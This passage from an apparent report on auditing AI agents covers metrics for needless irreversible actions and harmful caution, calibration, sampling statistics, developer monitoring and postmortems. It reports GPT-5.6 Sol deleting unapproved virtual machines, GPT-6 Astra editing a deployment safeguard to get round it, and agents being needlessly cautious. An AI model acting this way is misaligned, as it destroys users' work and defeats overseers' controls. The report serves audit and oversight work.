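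An auditor can also test an agent's stated reason by experiment. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests claims about which step ruined an agent's run. It resets the environment to just before that step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue, repeating this several times to see how often the task then succeeds. Similarly, if an agent says it restored a backup because database checks failed, an auditor could remove those checks from a copy of the incident and see whether the agent still restores the backup.

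### Four measures

Once an organisation has enough records, it can measure how well the agent weighs reversibility:

1. Needless irreversible actions: of the incidents where an adequate reversible fix existed, the share in which the agent took an irreversible action instead. A fix is adequate if its expected cost, on the evidence available at the time, was no higher.
2. Harmful caution: of the incidents where a faster or more drastic action was the better choice, the share in which the agent waited, asked or tried something gentler, along with the extra harm this caused.
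3. Calibration: how closely the agent's stated probabilities match how often each cause turns out to be the true one.
4. Undo success: the share of practice reversals that restore the earlier state in time, without erasing anyone else's work.

An organisation should always report an agent's needless irreversible actions and its harmful caution together, because the agent can reduce either one by increasing the other. Suppose two agents each handle 400 incidents. A needless restoration adds $152,500 to the average cost, as in the payments example when the chance of corruption is 0.3 and the corruption does not spread. A mistaken rollback adds $95,000, as in the same example when that chance is 0.6, the corruption spreads and no copy is possible.

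| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless irreversible actions, in 300 incidents | 6 (2%) | 15 (5%) |
| Harmful caution, in 100 incidents | 40 (40%) | 10 (10%) |
| Total extra cost | $4.7 million | $3.2 million |

Agent A looks safer on the first measure alone, but it costs the company $1.5 million more. For both measures, reviewers should calculate the probabilities from the logs. If they use the agent's own figures, an agent that overestimates corruption will make its restorations look necessary.

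Reviewers can measure calibration by grouping the agent's diagnoses by stated probability and comparing that probability with the share that were correct. Suppose the agent gives its leading diagnosis a probability of about 0.9 in 100 incidents and is right in 70, and a probability of about 0.6 in another 100 and is right in 55. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and their average, 0.125, is the expected calibration error. A low error isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent that is right 60% of the time can achieve one by always stating 0.6. Reviewers must also establish the true cause independently, since a fix can work even when the diagnosis is wrong.

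Good diagnoses do not guarantee good choices either. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) tested a diagnostic agent that identified the cause in all ten trial incidents. The six on-call engineers they interviewed trusted its diagnoses but were sceptical of the fixes it recommended.

Drills for the fourth measure should start from untidy states as well as clean ones. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a commit in Git did not fully restore the earlier state if the agent had made the commit partway through combining two versions of the code. Drills should also use the agent's real permissions and a time limit based on how soon the damage would become permanent.

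### How little a clean record proves

If an agent does something harmful at a rate *r* per action, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent actions is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so an agent with no harmful events in 1,000 actions could still have a rate of up to about 0.3%. If a harmful event happens once in 10,000 actions on average, an auditor would need to observe about 30,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 20 repairs a day that takes about four years, and the count may have to start again whenever the developer updates the model. Similarly, an agent that passes 20 drills in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 14%.

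These limits assume that someone notices every harmful event. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined 22 failures in one working agent system over eight weeks. Each failure went undetected for a time while every automated indicator looked normal. If an organisation notices only half of its harmful events, 1,000 actions with no recorded harm are compatible with a harm rate of about 0.6%.

Collections of public reports cannot fill the gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers 336 reports and warns readers not to use them to estimate how often agents fail in use. Public reports also usually lack the information an auditor most needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that reporting based on public data leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

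Drills help because the organisation can create a rare situation as often as it likes. It might simulate 200 incidents in which the agent has an incentive to restore a backup without first copying the current data, instead of waiting years for 200 real ones. The results measure how the agent behaves in that situation, but not how often the situation arises.

Reviewers can also check a larger share of the actions that could do the most damage. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are irreversible, 900 are compensable or hard to recover from, and 9,000 are easily restored or change nothing. Reviewers with time to check 280 could cover all 100 irreversible actions, one in ten of the middle group and one in a hundred of the rest. A simple random sample of 280 would include only about three irreversible actions.

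To estimate an overall error rate, reviewers must count each error in the middle group as ten and each error in the last group as 100. They should review the last group too, because an agent or its software may have rated a destructive action as harmless.

### What developers monitor

OpenAI logs how its staff use its coding agent, Codex (OpenAI, 2026). The logs can include users' requests, approval decisions, tool results, and the network connections that Codex's controls allow or block. When security software raises an alert about Codex, a separate AI agent reads these logs to work out what the user asked for and what Codex was trying to do. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected behaviour, an innocent mistake or something more serious. OpenAI notes that traditional security logs mostly show what happened, such as a changed file, and leave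 the reason unclear.

This kind of monitoring caught the earlier case in which GPT-5.6 Sol could not find the three virtual machines (computers simulated in software) its user had approved for deletion, and cleaned up three others instead. According to the monitor's summary, which OpenAI published, Sol had looked in only one part of the system. It shut down programs running on the other machines, forcibly removed working copies of code, and stopped after the user objected.

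Approval did not prevent the damage because it was not limited to particular machines. Software that compared the approved machine names with those in each command would have stopped Sol before the clean-up began. The decision record needs both lists so that they can be compared.

Auditors also need to monitor the controls. OpenAI reports that in a simulated task, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the safeguard to permit an exception and then tried to deploy. An auditor should treat any change to a safeguard, permission or log as high-severity, even if an engineer could reverse it in seconds.

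OpenAI now monitors all uses of Astra that involve tools, including those by outside customers. Its internal system alerts people who can stop the work. But reading a model's reasoning is a weaker check with Astra than it was with Sol, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditing also needs other techniques. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so it should still flag a deleted database. It is harder to tell from actions whether a poor repair was an honest mistake.

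Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best public figures on how often agents take irreversible actions. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from customers who build on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

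Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. They also could not always tell real actions from tests. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering. The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so it understates how often a whole task includes an irreversible action. At that rate, an agent that makes 125 calls during a repair would take one irreversible action on average. An organisation would need about 3.75 million calls to observe 30,000 irreversible actions.

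Anthropic also found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic therefore argues against rules that require a person to approve every action. Interrupting works well for mistakes that someone can still reverse, but it offers little protection against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, so irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.

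### Judging a decision after an incident

After a serious incident, companies often write a postmortem, a report on what happened and how to prevent a recurrence. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding in advance which events require one, including any data loss or monitoring failure. Google keeps its postmortems blameless by looking for causes without accusing anyone and assuming that people did the right thing with the information they had.

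In a postmortem, reviewers should likewise judge an agent's decision by what it could have known at the time. In the payments record, the agent was right to restore the database first, even though this looks like a blunder now that the database is known to have been sound and the release at fault. A copy was available and corruption was likely to spread, so restoring first was the better choice if the chance of corruption was above 0.125, and the evidence supported an estimate of 0.6. If the company responded by forbidding such restorations, it would make later incidents worse.

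Reviewers should judge the agent on the evidence it could easily have obtained, as well as what it actually read. If a ten-second check would have shown that the database was sound, the agent should have run it. A good outcome does not excuse a bad decision. PocketOS recovered its data after the deletion, for example, but deleting it was still a bad decision.

Reviewers can rerun an agent's decision, which they can't do with a person, by giving it the original evidence 20 times and counting how often it makes the same choice. If it restores without first making a copy in 12 of the 20 runs, the fault probably lies in its training or instructions, and other copies of the agent are likely to share it.

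Reviewers should identify the agent's mistake and also what allowed it to do harm, because "the agent made a mistake" explains as little as "human error". The postmortems in *When Errors Become Narratives* separate the event that started a failure from the weakness that spread it and the gap that hid it. In the virtual-machine case, the failure began when Sol could not find three names, and it spread because Sol had access to machines the user had not approved. Restricting that access would also protect against mistakes by the next model.

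Knowing how an incident ended makes it hard to judge the decision fairly. Before learning the outcome, at least one reviewer should therefore read only what the agent recorded before acting and say what the agent should have done.
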